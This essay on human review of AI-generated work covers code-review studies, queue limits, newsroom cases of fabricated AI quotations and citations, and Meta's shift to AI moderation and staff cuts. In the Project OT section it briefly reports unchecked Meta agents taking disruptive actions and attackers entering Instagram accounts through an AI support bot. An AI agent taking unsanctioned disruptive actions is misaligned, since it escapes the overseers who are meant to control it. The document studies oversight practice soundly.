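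The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while their silent approvals (those without a written comment) roughly doubled. A reviewer may approve silently because the change was fine, because they discussed it with the developer in person, or because an AI reviewer had already pointed out the only fault. But nobody can tell these cases apart from one where the reviewer approved the change without reading it.

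If reviewers had to leave a comment, many would probably just write "looks good". It would be more useful to ask them for one specific fact, such as which case they tried, and only on changes where a mistake would be serious. An employer that wants to know whether silent approvals are careful can plant errors and count how many are approved without comment.

The reviews that remained also became slower. He et al. compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month and found that those labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer from the first human review to the final decision. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received a commented review took at least 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. For all merged changes, it peaked at about 66 hours and then fell in early 2026 because more of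 them skipped human review.

### What stable revert rates can miss

The company's records contain no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers still merged most of the changes they proposed, although the share fell gradually from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all changes. In the week after merging AI-written work, developers opened more bug fixes, but they also opened more new features, so the increase in fixes wasn't disproportionate.

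This counts in the company's favour, because reverts should have risen if the dropped reviews had been catching many serious faults and nothing had replaced them. AI review may have caught those faults instead, or the newer models may have made fewer of them. The study can't separate these explanations, because the reviews, the AI reviewing and the models all changed in the same months.

The measures also have large gaps. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality once approval becomes easier to get. A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and undoes the change instead of fixing it with a new patch. A security hole may go unnoticed until an attacker finds it, perhaps long after the study ended. Code that is hard to maintain causes no problems until someone has to change it. He and colleagues had no records of outages or other incidents, and they say they can't rule out such problems.

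Customers can also experience more failures while the failure rate stays stable. If 2% of changes need reverting, 1,000 changes lead to 20 reverts and 3,100 lead to 62. At this company, reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times, compared with 1.8 times for all changes. Bug fixes rose 2.6 times, and nobody knows whether they repaired old faults or new ones.

The company is an unusually enthusiastic user of AI and has many new projects, so other companies may see smaller gains in output. It is still a good example of how a company can meet a target while human review shrinks, because the number it tracked measured only progress toward the target.

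### Public projects held up better

Review has not declined in the same way in public AI projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* covered 2,135 GitHub projects and counted a change as reviewed if a person other than its author had formally reviewed it. People reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use, a similar share to early 2024. The rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for changes with detectable AI use.

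That gap depends on how the average is weighted. In June 2026, people reviewed 71% of changes with detectable AI use and 79% of those without. These figures count every change equally, so projects that merge thousands of changes dominate them. When the researchers weighted each project by its number of core contributors, both rates were 78%. The lower rate for AI-assisted work therefore seems to come from some very busy projects, and contributors in general don't appear to review it less often.

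The accounts with the highest volume had much lower rates of human review. The researchers picked out 42 accounts that had merged at least 300 changes in a quarter, or about five every working day. People reviewed only 20% of these accounts' changes in June 2026, down from about half in early 2024, and the accounts' share of all merged changes grew from 5% to 15%. In projects that had been active throughout, the June rate was higher, at 44%.

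The researchers call these people "fleet operators", but selected them by volume alone and didn't check whether they were running AI agents. Some of them were merging large amounts of lightly reviewed work before coding agents were common. The comparison between AI-assisted and other changes is also imprecise, because many AI tools leave no trace in the record.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found that human review of agents' work became more common in their sample of public projects. The share of agents' merged changes that had no human review fell from more than half in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. However, whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the developer who gave the agent its task counts as a reviewer or as the author. Agents'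 work looks better checked when that developer counts as a reviewer.

An employer should settle that question before it reports its coverage, and should break the figure down by the person running the agents. An office can average 80% even if one person's five agents publish almost everything unread.

### More code, but few more releases

Extra output is worth little while it waits in a queue. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers to examine whether AI's gains in writing code lead to similar gains in released software. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Using all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits, or saved sets of code changes, by 180%. But the number of projects developers worked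 on rose by 50%, and the number of releases, the packaged versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

The researchers also looked at four app marketplaces. More new apps appeared from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the stages people still handle, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at the next stage. If it were 0, extra code would add nothing without matching human effort. At any value below 1, even unlimited code would raise final output by only a limited amount.

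The study didn't time the reviews, so it can't show how much of the loss happened there. Testing, deciding what to release and finding users also take effort. A release may contain more than it used to, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The data also leave out software that companies build for internal use. Still, an employer that buys more agents should check whether its published output rises along with its drafts. Demirer recommends moving resources to the late stages that hold work up, according to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

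### Five ways to close the gap

Suppose the agents' output grows from 1,000 items a week to 1,500. Checking each item for 10 minutes would then take 250 hours a week, but the six reviewers still have only 180. Each response in the table makes them busy 93% of the time again. As before, 5% of items are faulty and a 10-minute check catches 60% of those. The table also assumes that a shorter check catches 45% and an AI checker 50%.

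| Response | Escaped errors per week | Main cost | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit agents to 1,000 items | 20 | 500 fewer items | Items get longer, or staff publish outside the system |
| Hire three reviewers | 30 | $4,800 a week | New reviewers catch fewer planted errors than experienced ones |
| Cut each check to 6 minutes 40 seconds | 41 | Weaker checks | The detection rate falls and silent approvals rise |
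| Leave a random 500 items unread | 45 | Unchecked items | A sample of the unread items contains more errors than before |
| Let an AI checker decide on a random 500 | About 33 | Errors that only a person would catch | People find errors in a sample of what it approved |

Hiring costs the most money but keeps the error rate of the published work at the old level. Compared with leaving 500 items unread, it prevents 15 errors a week at $320 each, so it is worthwhile if a published error costs more than that. Existing staff whose writing the agents have taken over may have time to do some of the reviewing. They will need training, and they may not enjoy the change. In the blog posts and forum threads that Agarwal and colleagues collected, developers complained that reading AI-written code for hours was more tiring than writing their own.

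Checking every item more quickly catches more errors than fully checking a random sample, as long as the detection rate stays above 40%. Below that, reviewers would catch more errors by spending the full 10 minutes on each of 1,000 items and leaving the rest unchecked. An employer can find out which approach works better by planting errors in the work and measuring the detection rate at both speeds.

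Reducing coverage looks worst in the table only because the items were chosen at random. If the employer instead skips review of the 500 safest items, and these contain just five errors, 33 errors escape instead of 45. Many of the developers in Agarwal and colleagues' collection favour this approach, with people approving only the changes that matter and automated checks covering routine ones, but they disagree about whether automated review improves quality. Adding a second AI checker may help little, since AI checkers tend to miss the same errors. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

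Limiting output is the only response that needs neither more reviewers nor weaker checks. Open-source projects, which often depend on a few volunteers to review outside contributions, have tried several limits. Kilo Code asks contributors to have no more than three pull requests open at a time, and PocketBase has temporarily limited pull requests to existing collaborators, according to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026). The web browser project Ladybird accepts none from people outside its team, although AI may not be the only reason, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026).

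Such limits are fairly new. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026) found no caps on volume in any of the policies it examined. It also describes how the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying outsiders for reports of security flaws in February 2026, after AI-written reports pushed submissions to about eight times the normal rate. None of the new reports proved valid, compared with more than 15% in the past.

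A limit on the number of items is easy to get round by making each one bigger. *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) describes a single 19,000-line pull request to the software project Node.js, written with Claude Code, that led more than 80 developers to petition for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. An employer should therefore set its limit in minutes of reviewing time. It can also have someone approve each task before an agent starts, because turning down a one-line request takes far less time than turning down a finished report. The Ghostty terminal project similarly asks contributors to link each pull request to an issue that the project has already accepted.

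### When to pause the agents

Capping the reviewers' hours protects them from overload, but it doesn't stop the queue from growing. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for controlling AI output where mistakes are very costly, points out that an organisation must also limit what enters the queue. It relies on Little's law, which says that

average wait = items in the queue ÷ items finished per day

An employer can use this to calculate a queue limit from the longest wait it will accept. Six reviewers can finish at most 216 items in a working day. If nothing should wait longer than a day, the agents should stop taking new tasks when the queue reaches 216 items, or 36 hours of reviewing. They can start again when it falls to 108, a gap that keeps them from stopping and starting every few minutes. If the agents usually have 40 items under way, the employer should pause them at 176, because they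 will finish those items after the stop.

With 1,500 items a week, the queue grows by 84 a day and reaches 216 on Wednesday, when the agents pause. The reviewers need half a day to bring it down to 108, and the agents can then run for a little over a day before the next pause. On average, the agents run 72% of the time and produce 1,080 items a week, which is all the reviewers can check. The pause rule therefore also limits output, and the limit adjusts automatically when a reviewer is ill or the items get longer.

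Corrections to published work and urgent security fixes should go to the front of the review queue. Someone should also look at the oldest item each day, because a difficult report can sit untouched for a week while reviewers pick easier ones.

The rule gives managers a reason to hurry the reviewers, since approving 100 items quickly would let the agents start again. The employer should keep planting errors during a pause and compare the share that reviewers catch with the share they catch on an ordinary day. It should also require a named manager to sign any decision to lift the limit early. If the agents have to pause every week, the employer needs more reviewers, fewer items or a list of items that can safely go unread.

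## Tracing published errors back to the review that missed them

Even an employer that staffs and tests its review carefully will publish some errors. When somebody finds one, the employer can learn which check failed and why. Someone other than the reviewer who approved the item should lead the following steps.

1. Within the hour, save the evidence and correct the error. Keep the published text, the agent's draft, its log and the review packet, because a correction may overwrite them. If the agent could be repeating the error, stop it from doing that type of work.
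2. On the same day, tell the people who may have relied on the error what was wrong and, if possible, how it happened.
3. Over the next few days, look for the same fault in other work.
4. Within a week or so, establish who saw the error before release, what material they had and how long they spent.
5. Classify the cause and fix it. A month later, plant similar errors to see whether reviewers now catch them.

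### Correcting the error openly

On 15 April 2026, a reader on the social network Bluesky asked a New York Times reporter for the source of a quotation from Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader. The reader had searched Poilievre's speeches without finding it, according to *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting* (Cyca, 2026). An AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a transcript. The Times corrected the article on 1 May, 16 days after the question, and explained that the reporter wasn't a regular Bluesky user. Complaints should go to an address that somebody reads every day, so that a correction doesn't depend on the author noticing the complaint.

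The technology site Ars Technica acted faster. On Friday 13 February 2026 it published an article containing invented quotations attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software developer, who pointed out that they were false. Ars Technica removed the article the same day, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. But readers who followed the link found only an error page until the editor-in-chief published an explanation and apology on Sunday.

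A correction should also give the cause. In July 2025 the consultancy Deloitte delivered a report on the computer system that Australia uses to penalise welfare recipients who miss appointments or other obligations. The report cited books and articles that didn't exist. When a journalist asked about them in August, Deloitte apologised to its client but did not say that AI had caused the errors, according to a letter that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) later released. The omission mattered because any reference in a list filled in by a model could have been invented, whereas a typing error affects only one footnote.

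### Looking for the same fault elsewhere

The journalist had asked Deloitte about four references, one of which appeared on five pages. Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed a review of the whole report, and that review found more faulty citations and errors in the summary of a court case. Deloitte issued a corrected version in September. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) lists a further update with corrections on 3 February 2026.

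The search for related errors should cover other work by the same agent, other items the same reviewer approved, and items based on the same source or template. Australia's finance department asked Deloitte what it had done to find similar problems in its other projects, and wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025). Deloitte Canada later admitted that AI use had led to fake citations in a $1.6 million report for the government of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canadian Accountant reports.

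A wide search can uncover far more problems than the original complaint raised. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of newsroom cases kept by the trade publication Press Gazette, describes how Business Insider discovered that a contributor had used a false identity for two essays. Business Insider had removed 38 essays by the end of its investigation, over doubts about who had written them or whether they were true.

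A search that finds no errors is reassuring only if it covered enough articles. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) says that the site checked recent work and found no further problems, but it doesn't give the number of articles checked. If the site had checked 20 articles and found no invented quotations, the 95% upper limit on the share containing them would still be about 14%. An employer can often check all of its work for faults like these, because a program can look for each quotation in its source and each reference in a library catalogue. People then need to examine only the ones the program can't find.

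### Finding out why nobody caught it

The investigator should find the point where the error entered the work, then list everyone who handled the work afterwards. The causes of a missed error fall into five groups, and more than one may apply.

| Cause | Typical evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No review | Nobody but the author opened the item | Bring this type of work into review |
| Too little time | The reviewer had six minutes for a ten-minute check | Assign fewer items |
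| Missing sources | The packet lacked the document that would have exposed the error | Add it to the packet |
| Lack of expertise | The reviewer read the right document but couldn't judge it | Choose another reviewer |
| Misplaced trust | The reviewer could have checked but assumed the item was correct | Automate the comparison, or require a specific finding from the source |

The investigator should consider misplaced trust last, because it is hard to prove that a reviewer trusted the machine too much unless the records rule out the other causes.

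In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a 64-page summer guide that nobody at the newspaper's owner had reviewed, a company executive told 404 Media (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Only five of the 15 books on its recommended reading list existed, according to NPR's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The newspaper had licensed the guide from King Features, a company that sells ready-made content, and a freelancer had used AI to help write it. The newspaper's owner had never reviewed inserts from King Features, mainly because they came from a newspaper publisher, according to the executive's explanation in Willison (2025). The newspaper relied on King Features to check the work. In its public statement, King Features blamed the freelancer for not disclosing the use of AI and didn't mention any check of its own.

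Deloitte gave two accounts that point to different causes. In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) told the finance department that staff had reviewed the AI output under company policy and corrected some errors but missed others. In an apology dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". Deloitte needs a better check if staff did the required one and it failed, but if they skipped it, the firm needs to find out why and make it harder to skip. Logs of who opened which sources would help show which happened.

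The client also had a chance to notice the errors. On 1 July, three days before the report was due, the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) emailed Deloitte about broken links in the footnotes, listing them as formatting issues. A broken link is a reason to check whether the source exists, though these may have broken for ordinary reasons. The schedule in the email gave the department's staff only until the end of the next day to comment.

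At the Times, the AI tool had supplied a link to a video of the speech along with the supposed quotation, so the reporter could have checked it. The failure to do so suggests misplaced trust, perhaps made worse by haste. The newspaper's policy also requires editors to review material produced with AI, but its correction mentions only the reporter. It is unclear whether any editor had the link.

*Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*, by Dupré, reports that the reporter was working from bed with a fever and little sleep. The reporter tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an AI tool, which refused, then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. This produced a paraphrase, which went into the article as Shambaugh's words. Comparing the quotations with the blog would have exposed the error in minutes. The reporter's failure to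 do this can be explained by illness and haste, but that doesn't explain why nobody else checked the quotations.

The fifth case is a book review that the Times published in January 2026. An AI tool had added passages from a Guardian review of the same book to a freelancer's draft, and the freelancer didn't notice. Even a careful editor could have missed the copying unless they knew the Guardian review or used software to search for matching text. The editors therefore most likely missed it because they didn't have the Guardian review to compare with the draft. The freelancer could have found the added passages by comparing the tool's version with the original draft.

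The table records the five cases. The changes come from the organisations' own statements where they made any, and otherwise from press reports.

| Case | Who should have checked | Who found the error | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times, Poilievre quotation | The reporter and editors | A reader | The Times replaced the quotation but announced no new rule for staff |
| Ars Technica | The reporter and, presumably, an editor | Shambaugh | The site dismissed the reporter and banned using AI to extract or summarise material attributed to a named source |
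| Times, book review | The freelancer and editors | A reader | The Times dropped the freelancer and found no problems in earlier reviews |
| Sun-Times | The freelancer and King Features; the newspaper had no check | Readers | The newspaper now requires licensed content to meet its own standards and carry a label |
| Deloitte | Deloitte's project team | An academic | Deloitte repaid about A$98,000 and disciplined staff, and the partner in charge is leaving |

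People outside the organisation found all five errors. Errors that editors catch before publication rarely make the news, so these cases don't show that internal checks never work.

### What the cases can teach about agents

In most of these cases, a person used an AI tool for part of a job and put the result into their own work. The same person should have checked the output, and usually knew which parts came from the tool. With an agent, a reviewer may receive a finished article without knowing how any sentence was produced. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often agents make mistakes, but some of the same faults could occur in agents' work.

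The Times tool was fairly close to a research agent, since it found a speech and returned a link and a supposed transcript. An agent could return the same two things. The link makes the quotation look verified even if nobody has opened it, so a person should still listen to the quoted passage.

The book review shows why a reviewer needs to know what an agent has read. The Decoder's *The New York Times drops freelancer* suggests that the tool searched the web and that the freelancer probably didn't realise it could. With an agent's log, a reviewer could see that it had opened the Guardian review and then use a program to compare the two texts.

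Deloitte's errors came from editing that looked harmless. At the end of the project, its staff used AI tools to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. The department had approved a different AI tool, for analysing computer code, after Deloitte set out its risks and safeguards. Formatting a citation shouldn't change what it refers to, but a model asked to complete one may fill the gaps with plausible details. An employer that lets an agent tidy up approved work should compare the versions before and after, and have someone check any changes of substance.

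Press Gazette says the Sun-Times freelancer used an AI agent, but the freelancer has mentioned only AI. Either way, the lesson is to find out what checks a supplier actually carries out before relying on them.

A sixth case is closer to reviewing an agent's work. The newspaper group McClatchy uses a tool called the Content Scaling Agent to turn reporters' stories into new versions for different readers. In April 2026, it produced an article for the Sacramento Bee about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress, and one sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026) reports that the reporters who wrote the original story reviewed the new version and missed the error. The tool may not be an agent despite its name, but the reporters had the same job they would have had reviewing an agent's work.

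These reporters' knowledge of the facts should have made the check easier, but it may also have made the error harder to notice, because each detail was true of somebody in their story and only the combination was wrong. McClatchy had also told its journalists that the tool "does not add, change, or invent facts", which gave them less reason to look. The Bee removed the line without publishing a correction. A McClatchy executive said an editor had thought it unclear which witness the statement referred to.

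### Why a list of scandals has no error rate

Press Gazette's list runs from 2023 to October 2026 and covers many kinds of failure. Some articles were credited to people who didn't exist, including almost 100 that OpenAI traced to an operation originating in Iran. The Telegraph and Marie Claire Australia left a chatbot's remarks in published articles, and several British newspapers printed an AI-altered photograph of Thai police as real. The list also includes publishers that replaced staff with AI writers. Cleveland.com, the Plain Dealer's website, put a reporter's name on a story from its AI-assisted desk while the reporter was on honeymoon. Checking every fact in a story can still miss that kind of error unless someone also checks the byline.

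Some entries involve no known factual error. The Australian site Crikey, for example, removed four articles because their author had broken its rules by using ChatGPT for tasks such as proofreading. A count of the entries would therefore include broken rules and false identities as well as material errors.

The list can't give an error rate for AI-assisted journalism, even if someone sorted the entries. It omits most errors that editors caught before publication and all errors that nobody has noticed. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted articles newsrooms published in the same period, so there is nothing to divide the count by. A longer list could mean that AI makes more errors, that newsrooms use it more, or that readers have become better at spotting it.

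Two cases on the list do have known totals. In 2023 the technology site CNET audited all 77 stories it had produced with an AI tool and corrected 41 of them (53%). Editors had already worked on the drafts, so those 41 stories contained errors that review missed, and the count doesn't include errors the editors caught. Some of the errors were as minor as an incomplete company name. A journalist checked 53 blog posts by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive, and found quotations that couldn't be verified in 15 (28%). Neither rate would apply to a current agent, since one comes from an early tool and the other from one person's habits.

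An employer's own record of complaints has the same weakness. In the invented example, 20 errors get through review each week, or 1,040 a year. If readers report 3% of them, the record will contain about 31 errors. If readers become more suspicious of AI and report 6%, the number recorded will double even though the work is no worse. The employer can avoid this problem by checking a random sample of published items, which Press Gazette cannot do for the whole industry.

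### When the reviewer is at fault

A reviewer is at fault if they had the time, sources, knowledge and authority to do a check, knew it was their job, and approved the item without doing it. But if a check takes ten minutes and an employer gives a reviewer 30 hours a week to review 300 items, the reviewer has only six minutes for each. The employer has then decided that some checks won't happen, no matter who signs the approvals. The reviewer should still report that some checks aren't being done, and shouldn't record any they didn't do.

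Even a reviewer who does everything properly will miss errors. In the invented example, six reviewers share 50 faulty items a week, or about eight each. A reviewer with a 60% chance of catching each one has less than a 2% chance of catching all eight. An employer that dismissed people for missing an error would soon have no reviewers left. It is fairer to compare how many planted errors of the same kind each reviewer catches. If one reviewer catches two out of ten and colleagues catch nine, the employer should look at that reviewer's work, but if everyone catches two, it should change the task.

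By this standard, the Times had good reason to say that its reporter should have checked the quotation, because reporters know they must verify quotations and this one had a link to the speech. The Ars Technica reporter accepted full responsibility, but a newsroom shares the blame if it expects sick staff to meet deadlines or has no second person compare quotations with their sources. The Sun-Times freelancer told NPR that the mistake was "on me 100 percent". The freelancer was responsible for checking the list, but the newspaper chose to print 64 pages without reading them.

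Deloitte's staff are harder to judge. The firm says it had trained everyone on the project to check AI output against the sources, but it doesn't say in its letters who was responsible for checking the footnotes or how much time they had. Australian senator Barbara Pocock argued that removing one partner wouldn't change the firm's culture. Dismissing someone who knowingly skipped a check can be justified, but it doesn't show the next reviewer how to do the check in the time available.

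Employers also tend to punish the people who are easiest to replace. Cyca points out that the Times and King Features quickly cut ties with their freelancers, while the Times treated a bureau chief much more mildly over an invented quotation. Eleven days after correcting the quotation, the Times emailed its freelancers a reminder not to submit AI-generated material. The newspaper called this a regular update and told Futurism that staff journalists have separate guidelines. An employer should apply the same test to a freelancer, a senior editor and the manager who set the workload.

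Harsh punishment can also make errors harder to find. Vandermeersch noticed in late 2025 that two of the blog posts contained AI-generated quotations, but did not correct them. The journalist's investigation followed a few months later. Fear may not have been the reason, but a reviewer who expects to be fired for missing an error has a strong motive to stay silent about it. An employer can promise not to punish people who promptly report an honest mistake, and reserve dismissal for those who hide errors or repeatedly approve work they haven't checked. The organisation must still answer to its readers or clients whichever employee made the mistake, a principle reflected in the EU's rules on editorial responsibility.

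## Deciding whether to cut review staff

An employer that traces its published errors has a record of what its reviewers missed, but rarely of what they caught, because an error that an editor fixes before publication leads to no complaint, refund or correction. The reviewers' wages, however, appear in the budget every month. In the example of 1,000 items a week, a manager reading the accounts sees six people who cost $9,600 a week and still let 20 errors through, but doesn't see the 30 errors they stopped.

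Output targets also leave out checking. *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (May 2026), by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington, draws on an industry panel and conversations with organisations that use AI. It describes a senior manager at a large multinational who planned to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months but did not yet know how AI would make this possible.

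People at these organisations can now produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, but an expert then spends hours correcting it. Tate and Yang estimate that the writer used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, and that these shares have reversed. The employer may still save time overall. Suppose a report used to take eight hours to write and two to review, and now takes half an hour to write and three hours to review. The employer saves six and a half hours per report. But if the employer sets targets for reports per writer, it will see a sixteenfold gain, and a writer who produces 16 reports in a day creates 48 hours of reviewing.

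Some reviewers told Tate and Yang that they sometimes have to "let it go". Tate and Yang didn't measure hours or errors, so their account explains the pressure on reviewers but not how much damage it does.

### What halving the team saves

Suppose the employer cuts its six reviewers to three. It saves $4,800 a week and has 90 hours of reviewing left, enough for 540 of the 1,000 items. If 5% of items are faulty, reviewers catch 60% of the faulty items they check, and they choose items at random, then

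escaped errors = 50 × (1 − 0.54 × 0.6) = about 34

That is 13.8 more than before. Dividing $4,800 by 13.8 gives about $348, so the cut saves money only if an escaped error costs less than that.

The break-even loss for a single check was $296. It is higher for the cut because the six reviewers had spare hours. The employer saves three people's wages but gives up only 460 checks, a saving of $10.43 per check, compared with the $8.89 cost of ten minutes of reviewing. Some of that gain is illusory because the spare hours kept the queue short. If the three remaining reviewers are to be busy 93% of the time, as the six were, they can check only 500 items, and the break-even loss for the cut falls to $320.

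If only 1% of items are faulty, the cut lets through fewer than three extra errors a week, and it saves money as long as each error costs less than about $1,739. A small change in the agent's error rate can therefore reverse the decision, which is a good reason to measure it before discussing job cuts.

The employer might instead ask the three reviewers to check all the work, spending five minutes on each item. That would take 83 hours in total, which fits within the time they have. The result depends on how many errors they catch at that speed.

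| Detection rate at five minutes | Escaped errors per week | The cut pays if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (no loss) | 20 | Any amount |
| 40% | 30 | $480 |
| 30% | 35 | $320 |
| 20% | 40 | $240 |

Checking every item quickly catches more errors than checking 540 items properly if the quick check's detection rate stays above about 32%. The employer can measure that rate by planting errors. Without this test, the quick check is the riskier choice, because the employer could not tell from the approvals if reviewers were missing more errors.

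### Meta's moderators

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has been moving content moderation from people to AI. When AI removes a post before anyone has looked at it, the only human check is one the user can request by appealing.

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, once they had consistently outperformed its existing methods, and rely less on outside contractors (Meta, 2026). These contractors include Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which draws on a Financial Times report, adds that language models had already replaced roughly half of human moderation requests in 2025. Meta planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The Financial Times expected savings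 of billions of dollars a year, but Meta says its reason for the change is quality.

In November, Meta employees told The Guardian that the change had been "a mess". Infobae reported that some teams had shrunk to half or a third of their former size. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) describes smaller cuts, with some teams keeping half or two-thirds of their staff. The employees said the AI often misunderstands context, especially in languages other than English, and removes posts that break no rule. They also said users now find it much harder to reach anyone who can reverse a mistake.

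Meta replied that in its latest tests the newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more real violations. Infobae points out that the accounts of these tests leave out how Meta ran them, what counted as a mistake and which languages they covered. These details could change what the figures mean.

- An average can hide a group that is much worse off. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes on 90% of posts and 50% more on the other 10%, the average is still 13% fewer.
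- A lower rate doesn't guarantee a lower total. If the AI makes over 15% more decisions than people did, it will make more mistakes in all.
- The figures may describe an older model. Meta gave the same 13% and 10% in June, when it was also telling staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

Meta does publish one error figure. It reports in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. But most content is never at risk of removal. If moderators removed 200 of every 100,000 posts and 90 of those removals were wrong, the error figure would be only 0.09%, even though 45% of removals were mistakes. Meta also plans to use AI to help measure how much harmful content remains. AI models tend to miss the same things, so the measuring system may overlook some of the posts that the moderating system missed.

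The employees' account also has gaps, since they spoke anonymously and gave no count of mistakes before and after the cuts. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, logged 514 incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. That is nearly five times as many per month. Infobae notes that these are only the cases one organisation could document, and that they don't prove each decision was wrong or that AI made it. The number could also have risen because more people had heard of the group.

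Both accounts could be true. The AI may make fewer mistakes on a typical post, while the people who used to sort out unusual cases are gone. To find out, Meta could have the AI and an experienced human team judge the same randomly chosen posts, have specialists mark both sets of decisions, and publish the results for each language. It could also publish how long wrongly suspended users wait for an answer. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked for much of this the week after the March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they urged the company to share its test results and show how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

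### Project OT

Meta had considered much larger cuts to other staff. In January 2026 its leaders drew up Project OT, short for Organization Transformation, under which AI agents would do much of the daily work and smaller teams would oversee them. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026), found that executives had explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%. The plan had two rounds, in May and November.

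On 20 May Meta laid off about 10% of its employees. The night before, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had called off planning for a second round of layoffs. Reuters couldn't establish why. Employees were in revolt, some investors were asking what the spending on AI had achieved, and internal data suggested that agents weren't delivering the expected gains. Meta says the 60% figure came from planning for different scenarios and applied only to certain teams, and that it never meant to cut its whole workforce by that much.

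A count of output can mislead a company that is planning cuts. According to internal data reported in The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, changes to internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features rose only 36%. Major technical and security incidents rose 40%, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them. If those code changes caused the incidents, the number of incidents per change fell by more than half, but users still experienced more of them.

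The layoffs may not explain the incidents, because several warnings came first. Infrastructure teams reported signs of trouble in March, and according to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking disruptive actions that people were unlikely to take. Attackers got into well-known Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot in June, after the layoffs, but Meta had begun to let an AI assistant help users with login problems by March. To show that the cuts caused the break-in, someone would have to identify a check that a departed employee would have made and nobody else did.

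Accounts from the teams themselves are better evidence of harm than the order of events, because they describe how a cut does damage. In *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI*, Gergely reports that some teams lost 30% to 40% of their members and struggled with their workloads. Several lost engineers who understood critical systems when Meta reassigned those engineers to prepare training data for AI. These accounts come from conversations with people at one company, though, and the teams built software rather than reviewing it.

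Zuckerberg told staff in July that agents had improved more slowly over the previous four months than the company expected, and predicted benefits within three to six months. A forecast that is wrong by half a year does little harm to a research plan, but more to a company that has already dismissed the people who would have done the work in the meantime.

### Publishers that cut staff and added AI

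Business Insider, a news site, laid off about a fifth of its staff in May 2025, and its chief executive said it would go "all-in on AI". In December the site began publishing stories under the byline Business Insider AI News Desk. TheWrap's *After a Rocky Year, Newsrooms Push Deeper Into AI* describes a month-long pilot, overseen by editors, that covered subjects like lottery jackpots, political news and the deaths of chief executives. The editor-in-chief, Jamie Heller, said the desk was for quick stories that more reporting wouldn't improve much.

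The desk opened seven months after the layoffs, so it can't have directly caused them, though managers may have had something like it in mind. No one had published a count of its errors by early December 2026. The risks also differ by subject. A program can check a jackpot against the lottery's own website, but an obituary may contain a false claim about a person's career that would hurt a grieving family.

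On 2 December 2026 Business Insider announced that it would cut roughly another 25% of its workforce. *Business Insider Hit With 3rd Round of Layoffs This Year* (Katz, 2026) reports that the newsroom is losing a smaller share of its jobs than other departments. In a memo reproduced in *Business Insider layoffs* (Roush, 2026), the chief executive said that search engines and social networks send less reliable traffic and that AI now answers many questions directly. AI therefore contributed to the cuts by taking readers away, and the memo's explanation doesn't depend on AI doing the editors' work.

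People Matters' *Business Insider cuts 25% of workforce as online readership falls* reports that the company had already cut about 8% of its workforce in 2024 and 21% in 2025. If it had hired nobody in between, the three cuts would leave about 55 of every 100 jobs, not counting two smaller cuts in 2026. When a publisher loses this many people for commercial reasons, its remaining editors may have less time to review AI stories, even if nobody decided to review them less.

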